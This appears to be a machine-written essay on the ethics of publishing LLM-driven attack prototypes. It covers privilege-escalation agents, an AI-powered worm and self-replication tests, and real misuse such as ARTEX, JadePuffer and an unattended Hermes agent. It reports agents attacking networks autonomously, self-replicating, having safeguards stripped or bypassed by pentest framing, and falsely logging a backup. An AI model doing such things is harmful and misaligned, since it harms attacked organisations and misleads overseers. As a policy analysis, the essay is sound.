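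The gap of 11.5 steps doesn't convert neatly into months because the steps are not equal. The later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialized knowledge. Kimi K3 could have been stuck at one hard step that the next release passes easily, or it could have a long way to go. Its results also varied widely around the average, since it completed the attack at least once, according to the headline. The best run may matter more than the average for someone deciding whether to release a prototype, because attackers can repeat a failed attempt.

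The largest jump between models came in AISI's most recent network tests. On December 1, 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. Unlike the practice networks in most papers on attack prototypes, this network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The first model to beat AISI's small and weakly defended test network, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April.

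The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to attack, and OpenAI's ordinary customers would get refusals. Even so, an author who had tested a prototype on a network like this with GPT-5.6 Sol would have reported a score of zero, and the next generation would have made that score useless as a forecast.

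Authors who publish a prototype this month can combine that result with the usual four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models. Counting from December 2026, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between April and July 2027, or somewhat earlier, because OpenAI released its models before AISI published the results. This estimate could easily be wrong, since the usual lag may not hold for a jump this large. A paper can state the dates and the assumption behind them in two sentences, and anyone will be able to check the estimate by next summer.

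## Papers that looked ahead and papers that relied on present weakness

Few papers on attack prototypes contain a dated estimate of that kind. Some reassure readers that the system they describe, or the models people could run in it privately, are too weak to do much harm. Others warn in general terms that the danger will grow. Enough time has passed to check some of the reassurances against later results and to ask whether any forecast affected what researchers released.

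### Local models in 2023 and 2026

Before building Cochise, researchers in Vienna studied a smaller task, privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a computer tries to gain full control of it. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) used a simple harness to attack practice machines, each with one planted flaw. They tried it with OpenAI's models and several variants of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The Llama 2 variants did so badly that the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

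The researchers wrote in their ethics section that criminals already used language models, so nobody could contain the threat any longer, and that defenders would benefit from studying it. They judged that models running on people's own machines were "not sophisticated enough for performing privilege-escalation yet". GPT-4 seemed capable, but it was expensive and had safety filters, though people could bypass them. The researchers released the harness, the practice machines and the logs of their runs.

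When the paper first appeared, in October 2023, this was accurate and unusually frank about the filters. But the reassuring part depended on locally run models being weak, and in their conclusion Happe, Kaplan and Cito called for work on improving those models, which "would democratize the use of LLMs". If that work succeeded, an attacker could run a capable model privately and ignore the filters. The two statements are only a few lines apart, but the researchers did not connect them.

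A journal accepted a revised version in October 2025. By then the researchers had replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3, whose smaller version solved none of the 12 practice machines without hints. The ethics section repeated the judgment about local models in almost the same words. Two studies from 2026, both with members of the Vienna group, used the same 12 test scenarios:

| Model run locally | What the researchers added | Success |
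|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Nothing | 0 of 12 machines |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | 1 of 12 machines |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Better harness | 2 of 12 machines |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Better harness and hints | 8 of 12 machines |
| Qwen3 4B | Nothing | 41% of runs |
| Gemma 4 31B | Nothing | 81% of runs |
| Qwen3 4B | Special training | 93% of runs |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The Llama 3.1 rows come from *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026), which counted a machine as solved if any of three runs succeeded. The last three rows come from *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026), which used a stricter test, averaging ten runs per scenario and allowing half as many steps.

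Probst and colleagues studied why small models failed and added five known techniques to the harness released in 2023. The techniques alone raised the number of machines Llama 3.1 solved from one to two, as did a one-line hint about which part of the system to examine. With both, it solved eight, as many as OpenAI's GPT-4o solved with hints alone. Llama's result of eight therefore applies to an attacker who already knows roughly where to look. The researchers used a version of Llama with its safety training removed, because the original sometimes refused.

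Normann and colleagues trained a model half that size, Qwen3 4B, on automatically generated practice machines that differed in detail from those in the test. It needed no machine-specific hints. All its remaining failures involved one type of flaw the researchers had deliberately left out of training, so the 93 percent result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar flaws. They put the cost of training at about $121, and the model runs on one consumer graphics card.

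The reassurance of 2023 would have failed even without this work. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model that fits on a consumer graphics card, succeeded in 81 percent of runs with no special training. The judgment may already have been out of date when the journal accepted the paper, because Alibaba had released Qwen3 that spring and its 4B version later scored 41 percent without special training. The comparison isn't exact, since the harness had changed and the untrained model did much worse with shorter instructions.

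### Forecasts outside the ethics section

Probst and colleagues look ahead in a paragraph on future models. They expect newer models to reason step by step without being told to, which would make one of the five techniques unnecessary. They see no sign that models will soon learn much more about attacking Linux, because the relevant knowledge has been public for decades. They also expect models to keep overlooking evidence in the output of their own commands. In one test, every model reasoned correctly about a type of flaw but ignored an example of it on the screen.

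This is a reasoned projection, but it is meant to tell other researchers which results will last. In the ethics paragraph, Probst and colleagues write only that improvements in local models could make misuse easier and that defenders need to understand these abilities. They released all their code and data.

They found that small models have more trouble finding a flaw than exploiting it, and they also expected this to hold for newer models. Their advice to defenders relies on this expectation. They recommend limiting what an intruder can learn about a system and planting decoys that waste the agent's time. The results of Normann and colleagues already cast some doubt on that expectation, because an untrained Gemma found and used most of the flaws without hints. Had the forecast been part of the ethics section, the paper might have discussed how long its defensive advice would hold.

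Normann and colleagues had most of the numbers needed to estimate added risk. For an attacker limited to a consumer graphics card, their model raises the best available success rate from 81 to 93 percent, so p − q is about 12 points. It offers no gain in reliability to an attacker who can rent a larger machine, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model about 20 times the size, succeeded in 99 percent of runs. The trained model would still be cheaper to run, at roughly a fifth of a cent per success, and anyone who downloads it avoids the cost of training.

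The ethics section includes none of these figures. In it, the researchers call the dual-use risk "real" and say they reduced it by using only documented flaws, isolated containers and a limited test. Because the flaws were already documented, the model learned no secret techniques, but the other two measures protect only the laboratory. The researchers released the model, code and training data to support independent checks and defensive research.

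Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers suggest that the same training method could produce reliable local agents for other security tasks. This is also a forecast, but they mention only the benefits. Attackers could apply the published method to a stronger base model or to a different stage of an attack.

### Incalmo's five exploits

The first paper on Incalmo relied on a different kind of weakness, reassuring readers that the tool had only five exploits (pieces of code that attack particular flaws). Happe and Cito noted this in the 2025 version of their audit and contrasted it with how well Incalmo had performed.

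The contrast was sharper in the later version, *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), which tested the system on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The system captured at least one important machine or set of data in 37 of them, while the best comparison system, running the same Claude model, did so in three. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

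The number of exploits is a poor measure of the harm an attack can do, because an attacker needs only one way in. Singer and colleagues' own example, the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax, illustrates this. The attackers entered two web servers through a single flaw that had been public for two months, found passwords stored in plain text, and copied data from 48 databases. Much of the damage came after the first exploit, in the steps that Incalmo automates.

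The limit of five was also easy to remove. Singer and colleagues describe the design as extensible and say that someone could, for example, add a way to create attacks on unknown flaws. A stronger model might write such attacks itself. An author who wants to rely on a built-in limit should therefore consider whether a user could remove it with an afternoon's programming, and whether a better model would make it irrelevant.

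In the introduction to the later version, the developers give other reasons for publishing. They write that dual-use security tools have long helped defenders more than attackers, and that they expect autonomous testing systems to do the same. They add that real attackers already use language models and that earlier researchers released comparable tools. The first reason is an implicit forecast based on analogy. The analogy is reasonable up to a point, since better models will also help companies test their networks. But older tools improved when their maintainers worked on them, so their history does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more when a tool improves because its model does.

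The researchers also informed leading model companies, as few authors in the audit did, so that those companies could watch for such attacks and build safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the researchers from testing its reasoning models and GPT-5, which is evidence that safeguards can work. Open-weight models were a minor concern at the time because DeepSeek and Llama 3 could not carry out even basic commands correctly in the experiments.

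Warning the companies will become less useful as open-weight models improve, and Incalmo may speed this up. It also worked with small models, and Singer and colleagues concluded that the choice of model was not critical. The less capable a model has to be to run a harness, the sooner a private model will be good enough. The paper contained all the evidence for this projection, and the developers published it with all of their code.

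### The two papers that mention more abuse

Happe and Cito gave full marks for future capability to only two papers, AutoAttacker and RedTeamLLM. In AutoAttacker (2024), Xu, Stokes and colleagues studied the stage of an attack that follows a break-in, which skilled people usually carry out by hand. They considered it inevitable that language models would improve, and thought models might eventually automate both this stage and the break-in. Attacks on organizations, then rare and carried out by experts, could become frequent and require no expertise. They wanted to understand the risk early so that defenders could prepare.

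This forecast is more specific than saying that models will improve, because it predicts changes in both the skill an attacker needs and the number of attacks. The number of attacks is N in the formula for added harm, a term most authors leave out. The paper's experiments support the forecast only in part. According to Probst and colleagues, the two Llama 2 models in AutoAttacker solved no tasks, because they lacked the necessary knowledge and could not give their instructions in the required format. That was evidence of a gap between models in 2024, but not of how fast it would close or how many criminals would take advantage.

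Happe and Cito's audit lists AutoAttacker among the papers that printed their prompts (the instructions given to the model) but did not release source code. The audit has a separate category for authors who say they withheld code for security reasons, which suggests that Xu and colleagues gave no such explanation. The forecast may still have influenced their decision. Withholding only the code would be a weaker precaution each year, because better models make it easier to rebuild the missing software from a description.

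Challita and Parrend introduced RedTeamLLM in 2025 with a warning that researchers must develop such systems before criminals use them. That warning can justify publishing almost any attack prototype. To judge whether it justifies publishing a particular one, readers would need to know what defenders can do with the head start.

### A worm whose makers withheld the code

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The WannaCry worm of 2017 spread through one flaw, so people could stop it by fixing that flaw. A worm that carries a language model could look for a different way into each machine.

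Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a group led from the University of Toronto, built a prototype for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* to test whether a small open-weight model could already power such a worm. They released it on an isolated virtual network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and connected devices with common security flaws. In 15 runs of seven days each, it gained elevated access to an average of 23 machines and copied itself to about 20.

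The network favored the worm because every machine had a planted weakness and nothing divided the network into separate parts. Guan and colleagues call this undivided layout a worst case on their web page about the project. The result still shows that the model could sustain an attack for a week without human help or a provider's permission.

It also shows another way a prototype can become more dangerous without any work by its makers, even if its model and harness stay the same. The worm read published warnings while it ran and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

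In a dual-use statement before the introduction, the Toronto researchers identify the people their work affects, weigh its benefits against its harms and explain why they published. They avoided improvements that would have helped the worm hide. They consulted university offices and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat before publication. They left the harness details and the model's name out of the paper, and they plan to release the test network publicly and the worm only to vetted researchers.

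This is the most careful release among the papers discussed here, but the statement doesn't mention stronger models. The forecast is on the web page. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, which is slow for a worm, because it has to query its model hundreds of times per machine. Guan and colleagues write that this slowness gives defenders more time to respond, but that the window "will compress as inference hardware and model efficiency improve". They add that a future attacker could use the same reasoning ability to avoid detection.

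The forecast about the window includes a cause and a consequence that others can measure, but it would be more useful with numbers. If queries accounted for nearly all of the time the worm takes to spread and models ran twice as fast, it would reach half the network in about two and a half days. Administrators could compare that with how long they usually take to notice an intruder.

The researchers could also have considered how stronger models would affect their precautions. They attribute much of the worm's success to the harness, which supplies knowledge that small models lack. Better models will need the harness less, so keeping it secret will offer less protection. Withholding the model's name will probably delay attackers even less, since anyone can try the leading open-weight models that fit on one graphics processor, and newer ones will probably do as well or better.

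Withholding code can still give defenders time to divide their networks and speed up repairs. How much time depends on how fast models improve, so the case for withholding is incomplete without an estimate of that speed. The researchers also argue that criminals and governments are probably doing similar work, which supports publishing the warning but also suggests that the delay may be short.

### A forecast of rising success with open code

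Palisade Research made the opposite choice. Air and colleagues wrote that open-weight models' success rates on their self-replication task "will keep climbing", based on the rise they had measured across successive closed models. They expected each generation to bring the ability closer to running on cheap hardware, and thought attackers with few resources might soon be able to use it. They then published the experiment's prompts, setup scripts, practice servers and logs.

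The main text contains no ethics section and no reason for the release, though the researchers could have given several. The harnesses for the open-weight models were general-purpose coding agents that anyone could already download. The practice servers were much easier targets than a real company, and the published setup lets other researchers repeat the test as new models appear. However, the prompts save an attacker some trial and error, since the researchers had tried 22 variants.

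These arguments might justify the release, but readers have to supply them and work out whether the forecast weakens them. If success rates keep rising, the published prompts will produce more successful attacks, but newer models will also need less carefully written prompts. Comparing the published prompts with a single plain sentence across several model generations would show which effect is larger.

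The experiment also raised an ethical question. Most runs took place in containers on a single server, but in one test the agent copied itself across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers controlled every target and ended the test after three copies, but the machines had public internet addresses. Happe and Cito recommend consulting an ethics board whenever an agent reaches its target over the public internet, because an accident could affect strangers. There is no mention of such a review in the main text of the paper on the experiment.

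Air and colleagues expected the shortage of vulnerable machines with large graphics processors to ease as models get smaller and such processors become more common. The Toronto worm was designed to avoid part of this problem by letting machines too weak to run a model use one on a stronger infected machine. Forecasts based on one prototype's limits can therefore fail because somebody builds a different prototype, even if models don't improve.

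### Forecasts and release decisions compared

| Work | Claim about the future | Basis | Timing | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happe, Kaplan and Cito | Local models are too weak "yet" | Tests of local models | None | Harness, test machines, logs |
| Probst and colleagues | Some techniques will become unnecessary | Analysis of failed runs | Next generations | All code and data |
| Normann and colleagues | The method could work for other security tasks | Success on one task | None | Code, data and trained model |
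| Singer and colleagues | Defenders will gain more than attackers | History of older tools | None | All code, after informing model companies |
| Guan and colleagues | Defenders will have less time to respond | Cause of the worm's slow spread | None | No public code for the worm |
| Air and colleagues | Success will keep rising | Six closed models | "Soon" | Setup, prompts and logs |

No paper in the table gave a date for its forecast, although at least one easily could have. Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, so by AISI's lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would have matched its 81 percent between June and September. Anyone with enough computing power can check this now, because Air and colleagues published the test. If open-weight models are still far below 81 percent, the simple lag rule is wrong for this task.

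In this small group of papers, researchers who gave stronger warnings were not more cautious about what they released. Those who most plainly forecast rising success released nearly everything, and those who withheld the most left stronger models out of their ethics statement. The Toronto researchers may well have discussed the subject with officials before deciding, but a reader can't tell.

Several of these research teams already had much of what they needed for an assessment. They knew why their systems failed, which models did better and what an attack cost, and some had written about future models elsewhere in the paper. Probst and colleagues perhaps needed to add only one paragraph. They could have written that better models will probably make part of their published code unnecessary and that the advice about hiding information will weaken if models get better at finding flaws, and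 then said whether they would still release the code in that case.

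## Misuse of released attack tools in the real world

In September 2025, the evidence that criminals were using HexStrike-AI, an open tool, consisted of a few boasts on their own forums. Fourteen months later, the FBI issued an alert about a different open tool, ARTEX, and linked it to thefts from banks. None of the cases reported in between clearly shows whether better models made the difference, but the later ones come closer.

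### PromptLock and HexStrike-AI in 2025

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data and demands payment. PromptLock used an open-weight model from OpenAI, so no provider could have refused its requests. ESET knew of no victims. Within days, researchers at New York University explained that the program was their laboratory prototype. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website where people check files for malware, and ESET found it there.

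No criminal use occurred, so an assessment of future capabilities could not have predicted any. It might have included a warning that the prototype would become more dangerous as open-weight models improved, which is still plausible. The episode shows that experienced analysts can mistake a research prototype for criminal software, and they could presumably make the opposite mistake too.

A security researcher released HexStrike-AI as open source for authorized testing. It connects language models to more than 150 existing security tools. In late August 2025, Citrix disclosed three flaws in widely used network equipment, and criminals began discussing how to exploit them with HexStrike-AI. The security company Check Point (2025) reproduced a forum post whose writer claimed to have succeeded, and reported that others were selling lists of vulnerable systems they had found with the tool. Infosecurity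 Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* describes Check Point's observations as "chatter".

The claims became more definite as other people repeated them. OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents that draws on press reports, states that the tool "directly caused harm". Attackers were certainly targeting Citrix equipment at the time, but a boast on a forum doesn't establish that they used HexStrike-AI.

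Better evidence came in 2026. Google's misuse report that May listed HexStrike among the tools attackers were using to look for weaknesses, according to SecurityBrief UK. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that by November, Google's analysts had seen attackers run HexStrike during intrusions.

A forecast in 2025 that criminals would move from discussing the tool to using it regularly within about a year would have been right. The tool's maker had already worried about misuse and withheld parts of it, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*. During that year, though, the models improved and the tool became better known, and nobody has shown which change led criminals to adopt it.

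### JadePuffer and the Thai finance ministry

A real ransomware operation run by a language model became public on July 1, 2026. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) gave that name to the operator, whose agent broke into one server and then attacked a live database on another. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted databases and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

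Clark, who directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, has good evidence that a model wrote the commands. The agent once diagnosed a failed login and sent a detailed correction 31 seconds later, and its code was full of comments explaining its choices. How much a person did is less certain, because Clark doesn't know where the agent got the database password and could not see its instructions.

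Expel, another security company, emphasizes in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) that a human, apparently an unskilled one, still directed the model. It supports this partly by saying that the attacker gave no Bitcoin address. The ransom note Clark reproduced does contain one, but it is a well-known example from Bitcoin's documentation. The model may have copied it from its training data, in which case the operator could not have collected the ransom.

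Clark names neither the model nor the harness, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool came from research, a company or the criminals themselves, or judge what its makers should have foreseen. The operation fits the AutoAttacker paper's forecast that models would automate the work after a break-in. Clark found nothing new or sophisticated in any single technique, and some of the weaknesses had been public for years.

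Later that month, an espionage campaign against Thailand's finance ministry came to light. In *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, the security company Hunt.io and the independent researcher Diachenko (2026) describe 585 files that the attackers left on an open server while the intrusion was still going on. Logs among the files show an AI agent called Hermes exploring the ministry's systems with its requests for human approval switched off. One log covers a folder of personnel records, but Hunt.io and Diachenko found no evidence that any files left the network. They also don't know how the attackers first got in. The ministry has not publicly acknowledged the intrusion, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*.

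The AI company Nous Research released Hermes in February 2026 as a general-purpose agent, and by July it was among the most widely used. Because Hermes is neither a research prototype nor an attack tool, a rule that papers on attack prototypes must discuss future models would not have applied to it. An assessment by Nous Research might have mentioned hacking, but only as one of hundreds of possible uses.

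The case is more useful for estimating q, the success rate attackers would have without a published attack prototype. Happe and Cito expected attackers to keep using off-the-shelf tools, and these attackers did. If a popular general agent is good enough for spying on a ministry, a small specialized harness may add little. However, the attackers also had custom programs and stolen logins, so Hermes may have carried out only part of the attack.

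### ARTEX and the South Korean banks

ARTEX is the best-documented case because several organizations investigated it independently. A Chinese developer who uses the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on July 26, 2026, according to Realtid's *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker*. Like Cochise, it lets users connect any model they choose. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, criminals were misusing it by August at the latest.

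The attacks on South Korean banks began on September 27, three days after the developer released a new version. The security company CrowdStrike found the attacker's ARTEX settings on open servers, along with records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attacker had also asked Claude where stolen Korean data is usually sold. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates* reports that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers considered the attacker's abilities unsophisticated but effective.

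iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists four incidents from the FBI's alert:

| Campaign | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of the software company ConnectWise | More than 2,250 organizations' accounts | At least 162 compromised |
| South Korean banks | Several banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
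| South Korean gang, seven suspects arrested | More than 90 organizations | About 8.2 million records stolen, mostly with ARTEX |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organizations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |

The known success rates are about 7 percent for the ConnectWise customers and under 5 percent for Vapor Panda, though the true rates could be higher because investigators may have missed some victims. An agent that fails against 95 of 100 organizations can still do a lot of harm if one group can attack hundreds. A paper that reassures readers with a low success rate should also estimate how many attempts the tool makes practical.

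The attackers did not need the strongest models. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attacker-controlled ARTEX installations that the FBI examined. The bureau attributed this to the models' abilities, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when a user presents an attack as penetration testing. One of these models had already succeeded on nearly all the practice machines in the tests by Normann and colleagues.

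A useful forecast would therefore cover cheap, compliant models as well as the best closed ones, since authors who watch only the latter may miss the moment when a cheap model becomes good enough. For ARTEX, that moment had probably passed before release, so its developer could have identified the danger by running the tool with the cheap models of July 2026. Researchers who released similar harnesses in 2024 would have needed a forecast to identify it.

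On October 8, the developer withdrew ARTEX, citing misuse. Goh reports in *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* that the developer said the tool was meant to help organizations test their own security and denied responsibility for illegal use. Copies and modified versions, including a commercial edition, still circulate.

It is harder to establish how much risk ARTEX added than what harm was done with it. Attackers were also running HexStrike-AI and several other open tools, and the bank attacker had Claude Code. Without ARTEX, some of these people would have used other tools, though perhaps their attacks would have been slower.

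### Misuse reports from model developers

Some AI companies regularly publish reports on how criminals use their services. Happe and colleagues examined such reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that attackers mostly use models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, writing malicious software and composing deceptive emails, and rarely for new kinds of attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) also described attackers' productivity gains.

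There have been exceptions. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malicious software that changes its behavior during an attack. In May 2026, Google disrupted a criminal group that was using AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

The pace picked up in the autumn. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, September 8, 2026) quoted Google saying it had "not yet observed" fully autonomous attack pipelines against real targets. Ten weeks later, Google reported that attackers had for the first time automated both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without human involvement. Its evidence was a server running a system called exploit_agent, connected to several leading and locally run models. Google's statement was accurate in September,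 but it became outdated even faster than similar reassurances in research papers.

Most of the attacks were still conventional. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said that attackers mostly target known, unpatched flaws, only faster and on a larger scale. This fits Saxe's view that criminals take the easiest route. But a tool that speeds up attacks can do more harm, because a group that finishes each one sooner can attack more organizations. Some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

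For a future-capability assessment, these reports better support predicting more attempts by less skilled people than predicting new kinds of attack. Current tools are fast but easy to notice, and Google's analysts expect them to become stealthier and less dependent on people as tools and models improve. If that happens, advice to defenders that relies on agents being noisy will become less useful.

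The reports can't show how much of the growth came from better models, though. Between 2025 and late 2026, models improved, prices fell and more open harnesses became available. Google identified the cost of premium models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers, so cheaper access could explain part of the growth even if the best models had not improved. Separating the causes would require rerunning the attackers' tools with older models, as Palisade Research did with its own harness.

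### Why the record is weak evidence

Attackers hide their tools, so investigators learn most about careless attackers. The Thai case, the bank attacks and exploit_agent all became known in such detail because someone left files on an open server. A skilled group that ran a modified research prototype on a private open-weight model would leave far less evidence. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15 percent of cybercrime reaches law enforcement, and few incidents are investigated deeply enough to establish whether AI was involved. Even an attacker who uses closed models can divide the work among several providers so that none sees all of it.

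The lack of confirmed victims of academic prototypes is therefore only slightly reassuring. The same essay lists PentestGPT, which began as a research prototype, among the tools that cybercriminals use in real attacks, but names no incident. PromptLock certainly came from a university, but it had no victims. The tool used in the JadePuffer case is unknown.

Most of the detailed accounts come from companies that sell security products and gain publicity from being the first to discover a new kind of attack. This doesn't mean they invent cases, and police in South Korea made arrests, but readers should separate the evidence from the headline. The numbers can also change in retelling. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access to more than 2250 downstream tenants", meaning customer accounts, while IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*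 (2026) explains that the figure counts sign-in attempts.

The agents' own records are also unreliable and may make an attack look more successful than it was. JadePuffer's agent logged that it had backed up the data it was deleting, but Clark found no sign of a backup. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents on decoy systems between October 3 and November 5 but could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

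Even a complete list of attacks would leave out the benefits of publication. A company that runs an open tool on its own network and fixes what it finds can prevent attacks, but nobody reports attacks that didn't happen. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet by early November, but IBTimes UK notes that this count doesn't show how many belonged to criminals. Some may have belonged to companies testing their own security.

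It is just as hard to show that a warning prevented attacks. Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* (2025) reports that the number of systems exposed to one of the Citrix flaws fell from 28,000 to nearly 8,000 in the week to September 2, 2025. Administrators were probably responding to Citrix's own disclosure rather than to the alarm about HexStrike-AI, since Check Point's statement is dated September 3. To estimate what open attack tools do for defenders, someone would have to compare the number of break-ins at companies that test themselves with such tools to the number at similar companies that don't.

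## Conference rules and what a workable assessment would contain

The USENIX Security Symposium encourages an ethics appendix for the submission round that closes on January 26, 2027, but no longer requires one. A year earlier, it had the most detailed ethics rules of the six security conferences that Happe and Cito compared. None of the six mentioned future models.

### The rules in 2026

The table follows Happe and Cito's reading of the 2026 calls for papers. "Sometimes" means that a conference encouraged the item or required it only from certain papers.

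| Conference | Titled ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms | Mitigations | Discussion of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Sometimes |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Required | Sometimes | Sometimes | No rule |
| EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule |
| ACM CCS | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| NDSS | Sometimes | Required | Sometimes | No rule |
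| AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All six could reject a paper whose authors neglected ethics.

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) required every paper to include an ethics appendix of up to one page, and the organizers could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. Authors had to consider everyone the research might affect and list the harms they had reduced and those they had not. They also had to justify doing the research and publishing it as separate decisions, and the organizers reminded them that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice.

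USENIX enforced a similar rule the year before. Hantke, Mrowczynski and Drall (2026), who studied the ethics procedures of the four leading security conferences, report that more than 20 percent of the papers in USENIX's first round of 2025 failed, mainly because they had no ethics section. A missing section is easy to spot, so this figure doesn't show how reviewers treat a poorly reasoned one.

The 2026 rules of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also required an ethics section, but authors who saw no ethical issue could write "None". Reviewers could refer a worrying paper to a research ethics committee, which could recommend rejection. ACM CCS sent authors to the USENIX policy for detailed guidance. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS had only a sentence or two on ethics, and Happe and Cito complain that this leaves authors unsure what to write. AsiaCCS's 2027 *Call for Papers* asks for an appendix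 if a submission may raise ethical concerns.

Happe and Cito tried to trace each of the eleven dimensions in their audit to a conference rule, and future capability was the only one with no counterpart.

### Does a duty to anticipate harm cover better models?

The closest wording comes from the NDSS Symposium, a network and system security conference. Its organizers note that people may be harmed during the research, soon after publication, or "in the future". Authors must "anticipate and address" the bad effects the work and its release might have, and reviewers may reject a paper that fails to do so, whatever its scientific merit.

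Suppose a group releases the code of an agent that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, and discusses only the harm it could do at that rate. People will keep using the code with later models, so the group has anticipated the consequences of publishing for perhaps only the first year. On this reading, the NDSS duty already covers better models. Authors must also "address" the consequences, so a sentence acknowledging them would not be enough.

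But "in the future" may only refer to when a person feels the harm. Someone whose data leaks during an experiment this year may become a victim of fraud next year, even if no tool has changed. The duty also has no clear limit, since almost any publication has distant consequences, and reviewers would need a way to decide which ones count. Authors can leave out the ethics section if they believe their work raises no ethical issues, so a reviewer who finds nothing about future models can't tell whether the authors considered them.

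The first reading is more convincing for attack prototypes, because the authors control the release and can foresee the change. A reviewer could reasonably cite the duty when asking for an assessment. But the duty is a weak prompt for authors to write one, because they could read it carefully and never consider that a tool's model can be replaced. The NDSS Symposium kept the same wording for 2027.

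The 2026 USENIX rules came closer in practice to requiring this kind of assessment. Authors had to explain how publication might affect each group "now and in the future", and USENIX encouraged them to state and justify any assumptions about how likely different outcomes were. An author who calls a prototype harmless because it rarely succeeds is assuming that its users will keep the same model. The organizers also warned against copying the ethical reasoning of earlier papers, since an action that was once ethical may not be after technology changes. That warning would apply to a 2026 paper that repeated the 2023 judgment that local models are too weak to matter.

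### Two conferences change direction

For 2027, USENIX made the appendix optional. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper and can reject papers on those grounds. But the organizers expect most papers to need only limited analysis, with more effort going to cases that involve "new and/or substantive risk of harm". That is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it also lets researchers who build an attack prototype decide for themselves whether theirs is one of those cases.

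The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has become stricter about tools. Under a clause in its 2027 call, papers that develop new tools or technologies, including new modes of attack, should discuss in detail "whether and how these tools could be used for harm". This clause would be a natural place to add one sentence on future models: if the tool depends on a model that users can replace, the authors should explain how a stronger model would change the answer. The added rule would not apply to most security papers, including most papers on attacks that contain no language model.

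A broad rule can do damage. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to the list of goods they control. Happe and colleagues describe how researchers, companies and organizers of programs that reward people for reporting flaws objected that the controls hindered routine work, such as sharing flaws across borders. The United States declined to implement the change as first written, and the members narrowed it. A question in a call for papers is much less burdensome than an export license, but the episode is a reason to ask it only of authors for whom it matters.

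### Three standards from outside security

Since 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS has used its checklist to ask authors to discuss their work's negative effects on society. The guidance used through 2025 limits this to harms with a direct path from the research. For example, a paper on a better image generator should mention deepfakes, but a paper on a generic method for training neural networks needn't mention that it could help someone train a deepfake generator faster.

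An attack prototype has a direct path from publication to harm because an attacker can run it as it is. Replacing its model with a better one doesn't make that path less direct, so the NeurIPS limit doesn't excuse authors from assessing future models. It would excuse the makers of a general-purpose agent, such as the Hermes agent that attackers used against Thailand's finance ministry. Excusing them may be wrong when the program is so widely used, but it keeps the requirement manageable.

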